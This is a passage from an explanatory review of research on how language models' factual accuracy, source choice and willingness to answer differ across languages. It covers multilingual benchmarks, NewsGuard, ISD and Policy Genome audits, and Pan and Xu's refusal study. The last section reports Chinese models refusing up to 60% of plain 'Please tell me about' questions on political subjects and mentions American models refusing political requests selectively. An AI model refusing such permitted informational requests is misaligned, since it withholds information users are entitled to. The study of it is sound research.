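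Another model, Claude Opus 5, did most of the checking, and people reviewed samples. It found translation defects in 3.85% of the non-English test questions, and the researchers repaired them. In a question set checked less thoroughly, such defects alone could produce a gap of a few points between two languages.

### Accuracy and consistency

On PolyFact, the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 answered 54.2% of questions correctly in nine widely used languages and 42.3% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. It gave the correct answer in all 12 languages for only 5.3% of the facts, and was consistently wrong on another 1.7%. If the model knew the same facts in every language, the share correct in all 12 would be close to its accuracy in the weakest languages, around 40%, rather than 5.3%. If its answers in different languages were unrelated, the share would be about 0.03%.

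Accuracy and consistency can also improve separately. Von Rad and colleagues trained OLMo 2, an open model that learned mostly from English text, on the correct answers in each language. Its accuracy in the widely used languages rose by 4.1 points, but the share of facts it got right in all 12 rose by only 0.1 points. Another training method, which rewards the model for giving matching answers similar probabilities across languages, raised accuracy by 0.9 points and the share of facts it got right in all 12 by 4.7 points.

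Accuracy varies similarly across languages on quiz questions written by people. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 3,300 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 51% in English and French, 47% in Italian, 46% in German and Spanish, and 45% in Dutch. Larger models scored higher, but their accuracy still varied by language. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, scored 63% in English and 58% in Dutch.

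On average, a model answered 52% of the questions correctly in some of the six languages but not in all of them. Guessing can also produce this pattern, since a model that picked at random among four options would show it on 82% of the questions. A stricter count in the same study is more informative. For 181 questions, or 5.5% of the set, at least ten models were right in English but wrong in three or more of the other languages.

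### Judging a claim true or false

Researchers can also test a model's accuracy by giving it a claim and asking whether it is true. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. Half of the claims were true. The false ones paired a real subject with a wrong object, which makes them more clear-cut than most false news stories.

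The models had to reply with a single word. For each claim, the researchers subtracted the model's internal score for "false" from its score for "true", then summarised the results with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true claims score 3 and 1, and two false claims score 2 and −1. The true claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a model that scored every true claim above every false one would get 1.

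| Model (billions of parameters) | English | Average of other languages | Gap | Lowest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.116 | Arabic, 0.523 |
| Mistral (7) | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.130 | Arabic, 0.585 |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.040 | Chinese, 0.762 |
| Mistral Small (24) | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.022 | Chinese, 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (27) | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.027 | Chinese, 0.790 |
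| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.006 | Chinese, 0.862 |
| DeepSeek (67) | 0.875 | 0.830 | 0.045 | Arabic, 0.642 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.014 | Chinese, 0.820 |

Every model scored higher in English, by 0.046 on average in the published summary. The two smallest models had the largest gaps, and the smallest was barely better than guessing in Arabic, but larger models had gaps too. DeepSeek's published average, 0.861, matches its scores in the individual languages only if Arabic is left out. Including Arabic, as the table does, triples DeepSeek's gap and raises the average gap across models to 0.050.

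Ahmad and colleagues go too far when they argue that having every claim in every language rules out question difficulty as a cause of the gap. They took the translations from an existing collection, BMLAMA-53, without reviewing them. Five of the eight models scored lowest in Chinese, including Qwen, which was probably trained on far more Chinese text than its American rivals. Poor Chinese wording could plausibly explain part of the gap.

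The AUROC doesn't reflect a model's general tendency to answer "true" or "false". If a model's Arabic scores all rise by the same amount, the order of the claims stays the same and so does the AUROC. But users would notice the difference, because the model would now label many false claims as true.

For *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 true facts from Wikidata and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object with either a random entry or a more plausible one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the true and false versions as sentences in English, five other European languages, Korean and Japanese, producing 20,000 statements. Five models then labelled each statement true or false.

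The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 accepted 85.4% of the true statements in German and 88.4% in Korean, so it would have scored slightly higher in Korean on a test of true statements alone. But when the false statements were made by replacing part of a true statement with a plausible alternative, it rejected 56% to 58% of them in German and only 29% to 30% in Korean. Its German and Korean scores on a translated multiple-choice exam were only five points apart.

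Much of the gap on false statements comes from Llama's tendency to call Korean statements true. When true statements and those with a plausible false subject count equally, Llama's accuracy is about 71% in German and 59% in Korean, a gap of 12 points instead of 26. Qwen 3, with 14 billion parameters, tended to call Korean statements false. It rejected most of the false ones but accepted only 21.6% of the true ones, so a score on false statements alone would overstate its accuracy.

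Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean or Japanese, which may explain some of its trouble. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no comparable gap between languages, but it had the advantage of judging sentences it had written. Park and colleagues could check the quality of those sentences in only four of the eight languages.

### Missing and unexpressed knowledge

A model that gives the wrong answer in Arabic may never have learned the fact in a form it can use in that language, or it may have the information but fail to produce the right answer from it. The first problem calls for more training or a web search, while a developer might be able to fix the second with a much smaller adjustment.

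Ahmad and colleagues used a linear probe to distinguish between the two. As a model processes a claim, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its internal state. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to find the weighted sum of those numbers that best separates true claims from false ones. If the probe succeeds where the model's own verdict fails, the internal state contained useful information that the verdict did not reflect. For the smallest Llama model in Arabic, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.523 for the model's verdict.

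| Average AUROC over eight models | English | Other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.026 |
| Model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.046 |
| Loss between probe and verdict | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.021 |

Of the total gap of 0.046, 0.026 comes from weaker information in the models' internal state outside English, and 0.021 comes from additional loss between the internal state and the answer. Slightly less than half of the gap is knowledge the models have but don't express. The models also lose information on the way to the answer in English, but less of it. The small mismatches in the table come from rounding.

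The researchers then tried to recover the unexpressed part with a method they call RoSh, which shifts and rotates the internal state:

h′ = (h − μ₁)R + μ₂.

Here h is the internal state for an Arabic claim, μ₁ is the average state for Arabic claims, R is a rotation (which may include a reflection) and μ₂ is the average state for English claims. In the paper's toy example, the state has two numbers, and the final stage of the model uses only the first. Two true Arabic claims have the states (4, 7) and (6, 7), and two false ones have (4, 3) and (6, 3). The second number separates true from false perfectly, but the first doesn't separate them at all. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), and rotating the points clockwise by 90 degrees gives (2, 1) and (2, −1) for the true claims and (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) for the false ones. The English average in this example is zero, so nothing more needs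 to be added, and the final stage can now classify all four claims correctly from the first number.

Ahmad and colleagues calculated the rotation from 750 claims and their English translations, applied it at up to three layers, and tested it on the other 750 claims. They used the true and false labels only to choose the layers. The smallest Llama model's score in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841. Across models, the average score in languages other than English rose from 0.823 to 0.859, and the method closed 75% of the gap to English. That figure again seems to leave out DeepSeek in Arabic, where the score barely changed; including it gives roughly 68%. When they deliberately paired claims with the wrong English translations before calculating the rotation, scores fell well below those of the unmodified models, so the gain depends on matching claims that have the same meaning.

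The rotation closed 75% of the gap, but this does not mean that 75% of the gap was unexpressed knowledge. The rotation can't add facts to the model. It reduced the loss between probe and verdict outside English from 0.086 to 0.051, which is less than the 0.066 that the models lose in English. The corrected models therefore make better use of weaker information in Arabic or Turkish than they make of stronger information in English. If the correction had only matched the English loss, it would have closed about 45% of the gap. Reducing the loss in English too would reopen part of the gap.

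The probe may also overstate how much factual information a model encodes, because it picks up any difference between the true and false claims. When a false claim is made by swapping in a wrong name, it may pair two names that rarely appear together, which is easier to detect than whether the claim is true.

Von Rad and colleagues found more direct signs of unexpressed knowledge by tracking which words a model favoured at each layer. Given a Spanish question whose answer was London, OLMo 2 ranked "London" highly in its later layers but failed to produce the Spanish form, "Londres". Names that differ between languages also complicate scoring. Many Wikidata labels for people and companies default to the English name even in other languages, so an answer key may mark a correct local name as wrong.

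### Facts with more than one right answer

Some questions that look factual have several defensible answers. A person with dual citizenship has two nationalities, and a politician who wrote novels has two occupations. A model may be able to produce both answers but tend to give a different one in each language.

Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, looked for such preferences by having four models answer each question in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean, ten times at each of two temperature settings, with varied wording. Software converted the answers into English, and Manev used the Jensen–Shannon distance, usually the square root of the divergence described earlier, to compare how often each answer appeared across languages. Spanish and Swedish were closest, at 0.126, and Bulgarian and Korean were furthest apart,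 at 0.282. The distance was 0.125 for capitals but 0.405 for occupations and 0.397 for cities of origin.

These numbers measure consistency, not correctness, so the high figure for occupations doesn't mean the models were often wrong about them. With only ten answers per batch, chance may account for part of the smaller distances.

Manev also asked Gemma 3 questions in English but told it to answer from the perspective of someone from Germany, Spain or Bulgaria. In eight of nine comparisons, its answers moved towards those it gave in that country's language. The model could evidently produce those answers in English too, depending on the context.

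### Questions that favour English

Most parallel question sets contain facts that are well documented in English, because the questions have to work in every language. Park and colleagues kept only the Wikidata triples with labels in all eight of their languages, which left 2.1 million of 788 million. A famous film is more likely to pass this filter than a village school in Korea. Tests built this way can measure how well a model's knowledge of internationally known subjects carries over into Korean, but they contain few questions that a model might answer better in Korean.

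The trivia study took its questions from a collection with a strong French element, which includes another 5,340 questions that exist only in French. On the parallel questions, models did as well in French as in English on average, and some American models did better in French. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 66% in French and 63% in English. Whether these models do better in English therefore depends partly on who wrote the questions.

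The French collection also exposes gaps that translated exams miss. The hardest topics for the models included French cheeses and the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard, and the easiest included Alan Turing and Microsoft. Five French speakers beat the models on the six hardest topics and lost to them on the six easiest. Much of the missing information is easy to find online. With a search tool, the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters rose from 47% to 79%. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose only from 51% to 63%, so the gain also depends on how well a model searches.

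### Leading models

The strongest current models have much smaller gaps, at least on exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives scores for its Claude models on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of a widely used multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. The table shows each model's score in each language as a percentage of its English score.

| Model | Spanish | Chinese (simplified) | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
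|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Even in Yoruba, Fable 5.2 scores within 1.5% of its English result. Haiku 5.5 scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, so people who use a cheaper model in a language with little training text still face a substantial gap. The differences among Fable's scores are too small to rank its languages. For some scores, Anthropic excluded up to 1.7% of the questions because safety filters blocked them or the model gave no answer. That share is larger than Fable's gap in any language. The models also ran at their highest effort setting, which ordinary users may not choose.

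Independent tests of slightly older models gave similar results. In Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, a shorter version of the exam in 16 languages, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, at 93.2%. The Japanese version of the ranking lists that model at 95% in English and 94% in Chinese and Hindi. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95% in English, 94% in Chinese and 92% in Hindi.

Scores this high leave little room for the exam to show differences between languages. It also tests a narrow skill, choosing the right answer from a short list on subjects that English textbooks cover well. Llama 3.1's gap between German and Korean was only five points on an exam of this kind, but more than 25 points in rejecting false statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on those statements, which suggests that stronger models may not share the weakness, but this is weak evidence because it comes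 from a single model that wrote its own test sentences.

An overall ranking can also mislead someone choosing a model for one language. Gemini 3 Pro generally ranks above the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash on international leaderboards, but Flash did better on *ArmBench-LLM 1.0*, a set of tests in Armenian.

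## Audits of public chatbots on news and elections

News stories and voting deadlines change more often than database facts and exam questions, so chatbots often search the web before answering questions about them, and the search may return different pages in each language. In an audit of public chatbots, researchers put a fixed list of such questions to the products people use and grade the answers. The results are closer to users' experience than results from testing a bare model, but they combine the effects of the model, its hidden instructions, its filters and its search tool.

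### False claims in English and Mandarin

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and keeps a database of false claims, regularly audits chatbots. For *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, its analysts Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China social media users. Five claims were about Taiwan and five about international events such as the war in Iran. For each claim, they wrote three prompts in each language: an innocent one with a neutral question about the claim, a leading one that requested details as if the claim were true, and a malign one meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation.

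The headline result covers only the innocent and leading prompts, which represent typical users. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin answers. One innocent prompt asked whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. Vibe, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, replied in English that there was no credible evidence of one. In Mandarin, it said the petition was real and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency.

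Eight of the 11 chatbots did worse in Mandarin, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. Each chatbot's rate in each language is based on only 20 answers, two for each claim. Meta AI had the largest relative gap, with two false answers in English (10%) and five in Mandarin (25%). Even if it were equally prone to error in both languages, seven false answers would split at least this unevenly by chance about 40% of the time. ChatGPT gave five false answers across both languages (13%), so it may have given only one more in English than in Mandarin. DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot in the test, gave six false answers in English and ten in Mandarin.

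The overall gap is more reliable because it rests on 220 answers in each language. Its simple confidence interval runs from about 1 to 17 points. But those answers covered only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated in Mandarin and none repeated in English would by itself produce a gap of 10 points.

The gap between languages also varied by subject. The chatbots repeated false claims about Taiwan in 33% of English answers and 38% of Mandarin ones, compared with 15% and 25% for claims about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that the rates for Taiwan are higher because few international outlets cover its local news, so Chinese state media fill the search results. This would make English answers about Taiwan less accurate too, which is consistent with the smaller gap between languages on that subject.

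It isn't clear exactly which products they tested. Their list may be out of date, since it includes Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, the versions in NewsGuard's audit of early 2025, alongside the much newer ChatGPT-5.5.

Lin and Blachez also found stock phrases of Chinese propaganda, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones. An answer can contain such a phrase without repeating any of the false claims. When the analysts asked Inflection's chatbot in English for a post about a Taiwanese minister's supposed banquet in New York, it refused to misrepresent events. In Mandarin it didn't write the post either, but replied with the phrase about Taiwan and called it the consensus of the international community. This is state-aligned framing, the adoption of a government's official account or wording. The percentages are inexact, because official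 phrases have a fixed wording in Chinese but several English translations, which makes them easier to miss in English. Lin and Blachez also don't explain how they treated answers that merely quoted Beijing's position.

They attribute the language gap to the chatbots' sources. The Mandarin answers cited the Chinese sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times, while the English answers cited no Sputnik site. Questions in Mandarin can also lead chatbots to cite propaganda in English. Asked in Mandarin about the petition, Microsoft's Copilot cited an English-language site that the French government's foreign interference watchdog has linked to Chinese state media employees.

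Few of the companies engaged with the findings. Perplexity said its chatbot's behaviour can vary with the language and the model used, and that users should check answers against the cited sources. Mistral said it filters disinformation out of its training data and blocks untrustworthy sites, and acknowledged that reliability varies by language. Inflection pointed to its guardrails and its standing advice to double-check important information. Meta said it was reviewing the answers, and Microsoft asked questions but made no comment. OpenAI, You.com, xAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek didn't reply. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it licenses its database of false claims to AI companies.

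### How non-answers change the headline

NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025), an earlier audit of ten chatbots in seven languages, reports failure rates of 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in English and German, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. English was in the middle, so these figures don't support a general rule that chatbots do worse outside English.

They also can't be compared with the 24% and 33% of 2026. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counts a response as a failure if it contains a false claim or is a "non-response", where the chatbot doesn't answer. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in response to 30% of questions in both English and Russian, but doesn't answer 5% of the English questions and 20% of the Russian ones. Its failure rates are 35% and 50%, although it spreads no more falsehoods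 in Russian.

NewsGuard justifies this rule by arguing that developers should offer accurate information about the news rather than avoid the subject. That is a fair standard for a product, but measuring how often chatbots mislead people requires a different one. NewsGuard once used the opposite rule in an audit of Russian disinformation, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* summarises. It counted 144 refusals among 570 answers as free of misinformation. Of the other answers, 152 repeated a false claim outright, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer and 245 debunked it.

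In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) counted 94 false answers, 38 non-answers and 198 debunks, and reported a failure rate of 40%. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that in August 2024, chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time and gave no answer 31% of the time. In August 2025, the figures were 35% and 0%. The table shows each of these results under three rules.

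| Audit | Non-answers count as harmless | Non-answers dropped | Non-answers count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian disinformation (570 answers) | 32% | 42% | 57% |
| June 2025 (330 answers) | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 26% | 49% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the chatbots came to score much worse under the first rule and much better under the third. NewsGuard links the change to web search, because chatbots that could look up recent events stopped declining to discuss them. The same problem affects a comparison of two languages if a chatbot searches the web or declines to answer more often in one of them.

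### Voting information in English and Spanish

In June 2026, ahead of that November's US elections, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models about voting in ten states, in English and Spanish (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). For each state, it asked 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five leading questions, such as whether voting machines can be hacked, based on false or misleading claims. The models had web search available for all 2,400 answers.

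The researchers first wrote a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources. A language model then compared the chatbots' answers with these and flagged possible problems, and seven analysts graded the chatbots' answers. The top grade went to answers that were accurate, specific and clear. The second went to answers with a correct core but a gap or ambiguity that could cause a voter trouble, such as a missed deadline or a rejected ballot. The third was for outdated answers and the fourth for other verifiable errors. The analysts recorded refusals separately.

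Across all models, 71% of English answers and 55% of Spanish answers earned the top grade.

| Model | English | Spanish | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 60–64% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 50% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 |

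The Spanish figures for Grok and Sonnet are their English figures minus the published gaps. Gemini's range is inferred from its gap of more than 20 points and its absence from the list of models that fell short on over 40% of Spanish questions. Each percentage is based on 150 answers, so chance could explain the gap for GPT-5.5 or Grok alone, but it is much less likely to explain why all six models did worse in Spanish.

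About 64% of the decline came from incomplete or ambiguous answers. Outdated and inaccurate answers together rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones but more often left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot. Some translated terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices. Only 42% of Spanish answers about whether people can vote by mail earned the top grade, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

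The models made serious errors in both languages. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4 instead of November 3. When asked about mistakes on Pennsylvania mail ballots, every model wrongly said in at least one language that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could by itself invalidate the ballot. A court had ruled that out in 2025.

The English and Spanish prompts don't match perfectly. In Michigan, the English prompt about voting by mail includes a second question, whether voters must request a ballot before every election, which the Spanish version omits. A chatbot could easily give a fuller answer to the longer prompt. But the Arizona and Colorado versions match closely, so this difference can't explain the whole gap.

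To check the grading, analysts reread 300 answers to the questions on which a model's English and Spanish grades differed most. This is a good way to find mistakes that exaggerate the gap between the languages, but it can't find mistakes that hide a gap.

The language gap nearly disappeared on the leading questions. Chatbots refuted the misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, according to a model judge. The analysts checked a 5% sample of its grades. Fact-checkers have covered many of these claims extensively, such as fraud in the 2020 election, but the Spanish answers gave readers less help in verifying the claims. About 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers cited no sources, while 81% of English answers and 69% of Spanish ones directed the user to an official source.

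De la Fuente and colleagues used the models that each company offers to free users. They tested Meta's chatbot by hand in its public version but reached the other five through an interface for programmers, so they may have missed instructions or election safeguards that the companies add in their own apps. They asked each question only once. They also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the error rates are probably higher than for a typical state.

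### Separate checks for facts and for language

Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) checks whether each answer matches the researched facts and whether a model's answers differ in meaning between languages. Comparing languages alone would miss a chatbot that gives voters the same wrong deadline in every language. Policy Genome, which carries out audits on commission, ran 23 of them in late September 2026 on elections, wars and foreign influence. It repeated the questions in several rounds, with web search on in ten audits and off in the rest.

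The clearest factual difference concerned Romania, where a court annulled the 2024 presidential election after the first round. Policy Genome asked chatbots why the first round was annulled, with search off. In two of three test rounds, Alibaba's model Qwen3.7 Plus acknowledged the annulment in Russian but said in English and Romanian that no annulment had taken place. When Policy Genome asked a differently worded question about the same election, Qwen confirmed the annulment in English in all three rounds, so its answers evidently depended on the wording as well as the language.

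Other differences concerned the meaning of a political label. Policy Genome asked Grok 4.6 in five rounds, three without search and two with it, whether the National Rally, Marine Le Pen's party, is pro-Russian. Every answer in Ukrainian opened with "yes" and every one in French with "no". Both sets of answers acknowledged the party's ties to Russia, but the French ones used a narrower definition of "pro-Russian", such as acting on the Kremlin's behalf. A fact check could pass both sets, but readers of the two versions who saw only the first word would reach opposite conclusions.

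Omissions can also differ by language. When Policy Genome asked about Russian interference in French presidential elections, the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in English, Russian and German mentioned attacks on likely 2027 candidates, but its answers in all three French test rounds did not. The question did not specify an election year, which may explain part of the difference.

Policy Genome confirmed no difference in meaning between languages for any of the seven models it tested on two questions about US elections. The questions were whether the president can cancel or postpone the 2026 congressional elections, and whether non-citizens vote in large enough numbers to change federal results. American law and fact-checkers have covered both subjects thoroughly, much like the fraud claims in ISD's study. Policy Genome's more striking examples come from a small number of questions, so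 they show that such differences occur but not how common they are.

### Russian sources and web search

Early evidence on sources suggested that the prompt language mattered little. In *Talking points*, a study for ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. About 18% of the 300 answers cited Russian state media or other sources tied to the Russian state. Such sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. Wording had a larger effect. Chatbots cited these sources 11% of the time for neutral questions, 18% for biased questions, and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian position. Many of the same sources also appeared in answers to prompts in different languages. For example, ChatGPT cited the same English article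 from the Russian outlet RT, reposted on an Azerbaijani site, in response to prompts in Italian, Spanish and German.

None of those prompts was in Russian, and later studies that included Russian found much larger differences. In Policy Genome's ten audits with search on, Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian answers and none of the 98 matching English answers. Seven of the 14 answers came from Mistral's model. The counts are minimums because some of the saved lists of search results are incomplete, and the models didn't necessarily use every page in their results.

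In *LLM grooming, measured*, a study of Latvia's October 2026 parliamentary election, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined the citations in chatbot answers. The researchers, who work at a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, collected 18,263 answers over ten weeks from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews. They used 54 questions in three languages and collected about 28 answers per question, language and product, so chance affects their results far less than those of an audit that asks each question once. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian answers.

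These figures depend on what counts as a hostile source. The most cited one was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an account of the study by the Estonian blog Propastop, reports that the rates fall to 17.8%, 6.6% and 1.4% when only sources directly owned by a hostile state are counted. The order of the languages stays the same.

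Answers that cited these sources were mostly accurate. Claude, for instance, used material from Russia's election commission to describe Latvia's electoral system, although Latvian official sites carry the same information. The researchers were more concerned that chatbots made such sources look trustworthy. Only 5.4% of answers citing the most common hostile state media identified them as such.

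In the same team's comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of Russian answers, 0.1% of Swedish ones and fewer than 1% of those in Arabic and Somali. The problem is therefore specific to Russian rather than common to all minority languages. Covert manipulation seems to have played a small part. The Pravda network, a Russia-linked group of sites suspected of publishing material in bulk so that chatbots will pick it up, supplied only 1% of the hostile citations in Latvia, far fewer than overt sources such as Sputnik and Russia's foreign ministry.

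Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the language differences come mainly from how the products find and select pages, partly because citations of hostile sources didn't increase before the election. That is evidence against a last-minute campaign, but the trend would also be flat if Russian publishing had been steady for years. The differences between products support the conclusion better. Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI's search service in 16.8%. All four can draw on the same Russian-language web, so a company's choices must affect how much of this material its users see.

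The same model can adopt a source's position in one answer and only report it in another. For *A sanctioned site's arguments in an AI answer about Armenia's election* (2026), Policy Genome asked Mistral Medium 3.5 in Russian whether Armenia's 2026 election had denied voters a real choice. In two rounds, the search returned the same article from a site under EU sanctions. One answer repeated the article's arguments in the same order and concluded that voters had largely lost a full choice. The other cited international observers, said voters had a real choice, and attributed the article's arguments to "some analysts".

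The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on stories that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Claude read more Russian state-aligned sites than Mistral did, but when it repeated a claim, it presented it as true less often (28% against 48%). The study also compared Claude's answers with and without a block on 191 sites. The block reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but blocking the sites did not reliably prevent Claude from agreeing with such claims.

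GDI also found that Claude sometimes searched without producing citations. A study that counts only links will miss those sources, and will compare languages unfairly if this happens more often in one of them.

### Separating language from search

A Spanish-speaking voter who misses a deadline because a chatbot left it out has been let down whether the fault lies in the model or the search tool, and audits are the most direct way to find such problems. The harm to users also depends on what they would use instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, found that chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than search engines did. The test counted a search engine as failing when the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

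These audits can't isolate the cause of the gap between languages, which developers need to know to close it. Changing the prompt language changes the search results, the facts the model recalls, the parts of its training text it draws on (including state media, as Waight and colleagues found) and possibly the filters that apply. Lin and Blachez plausibly attribute the gap they found to the sources available in Mandarin. But in ISD's study of voting questions, the Spanish answers were much less complete than the English ones, even though the mix of sources was similar.

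Turning search off only partly separates the model's effect from that of search. Grok's opposite verdicts on Le Pen's party appeared with and without search, so search can't be their only cause. But without search, a model answers from what it learned in training, which may be weaker in one language, so the remaining gap may not equal the model's share of the original gap.

A cleaner test would use one fixed version of the model and supply the web pages directly. Researchers could ask the same question in English and Russian, each once with a set of English pages and once with a set of Russian ones. If the answers changed with the pages, the search results would be the more likely cause. If they changed with the language of the question while the pages stayed the same, the cause would lie in the model. Researchers can run this test through a developer interface with search turned off, but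 not in a consumer chatbot that chooses its own pages.

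## Refusals and evasive answers to political questions

A chatbot may answer a political question in one language and refuse or deflect it in another. A study that counts only open refusals misses the deflections and can misjudge which of two languages gets more non-answers. Most of the research concerns Chinese models and Chinese politics, but American models also refuse political requests selectively.

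### Refusal rates on Chinese politics

Each of Pan and Xu's 145 questions is "Please tell me about" followed by a person, event, law or organisation. The subjects range from Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, to China's Charity Law.

Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models and five American ones. DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o date from 2025 and the other seven from 2023. They ran all 100 conversations in both languages on every model except Baidu's Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese and with fewer conversations. They measured how often each model refused, how long its answers were, and how many were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key parts of the correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist who was arrested.

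The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. Ranges cover different temperature settings.

| Model | Refused | Average length in characters | Length without refusals | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% | 172 | 337 | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% | 265–279 | 386–425 | 21–23% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% | 180–184 | 244–251 | 18% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% | 422 | 447 | 9% |
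| Llama 2, "uncensored" version (US) | 3% | 319 | 328 | not graded |
| GPT-4 (US) | 2% | 377–387 | 382–390 | 10–11% |
| Llama 2 (US) | 1% | 315 | 318 | not graded |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 0% | 513–518 | 513–518 | 6–7% |
| GPT-4o (US) | 0% | 965–998 | 965–998 | 8% |

Even ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, refused more than three times as often as any American model. The Chinese models most often refused questions about democratic movements, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and least often refused questions about leaders, policies and historical disasters.

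The evidence that Chinese models give shorter answers is weaker. Pan and Xu still found a difference after excluding refusals, which are short and pull down the average. But that difference depends heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote almost 1,000 characters per answer. Without it, the American models average about 390 characters and the Chinese ones about 360. Comparing each model's answers on different sets of questions is more informative. When DeepSeek did answer, it wrote about 590 characters on the 30 less sensitive questions and about 405 on the full list, according to figures in Pan and Xu's supplement. That is a drop of 31%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o and 7% for GPT-4.

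The two groups overlap in accuracy. BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave completely inaccurate answers about as often as OpenAI's models, and their differences from GPT-3.5 could be due to chance. But BaiChuan's 8% is a share of all its responses, most of which were refusals. If refusals were not counted as inaccurate, as that low figure implies, then about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate, as were about a third of DeepSeek's, and only ChatGLM still matches the OpenAI models. Pan and Xu's accuracy grades agreed with human judgement 83% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

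### Three kinds of inaccurate answer

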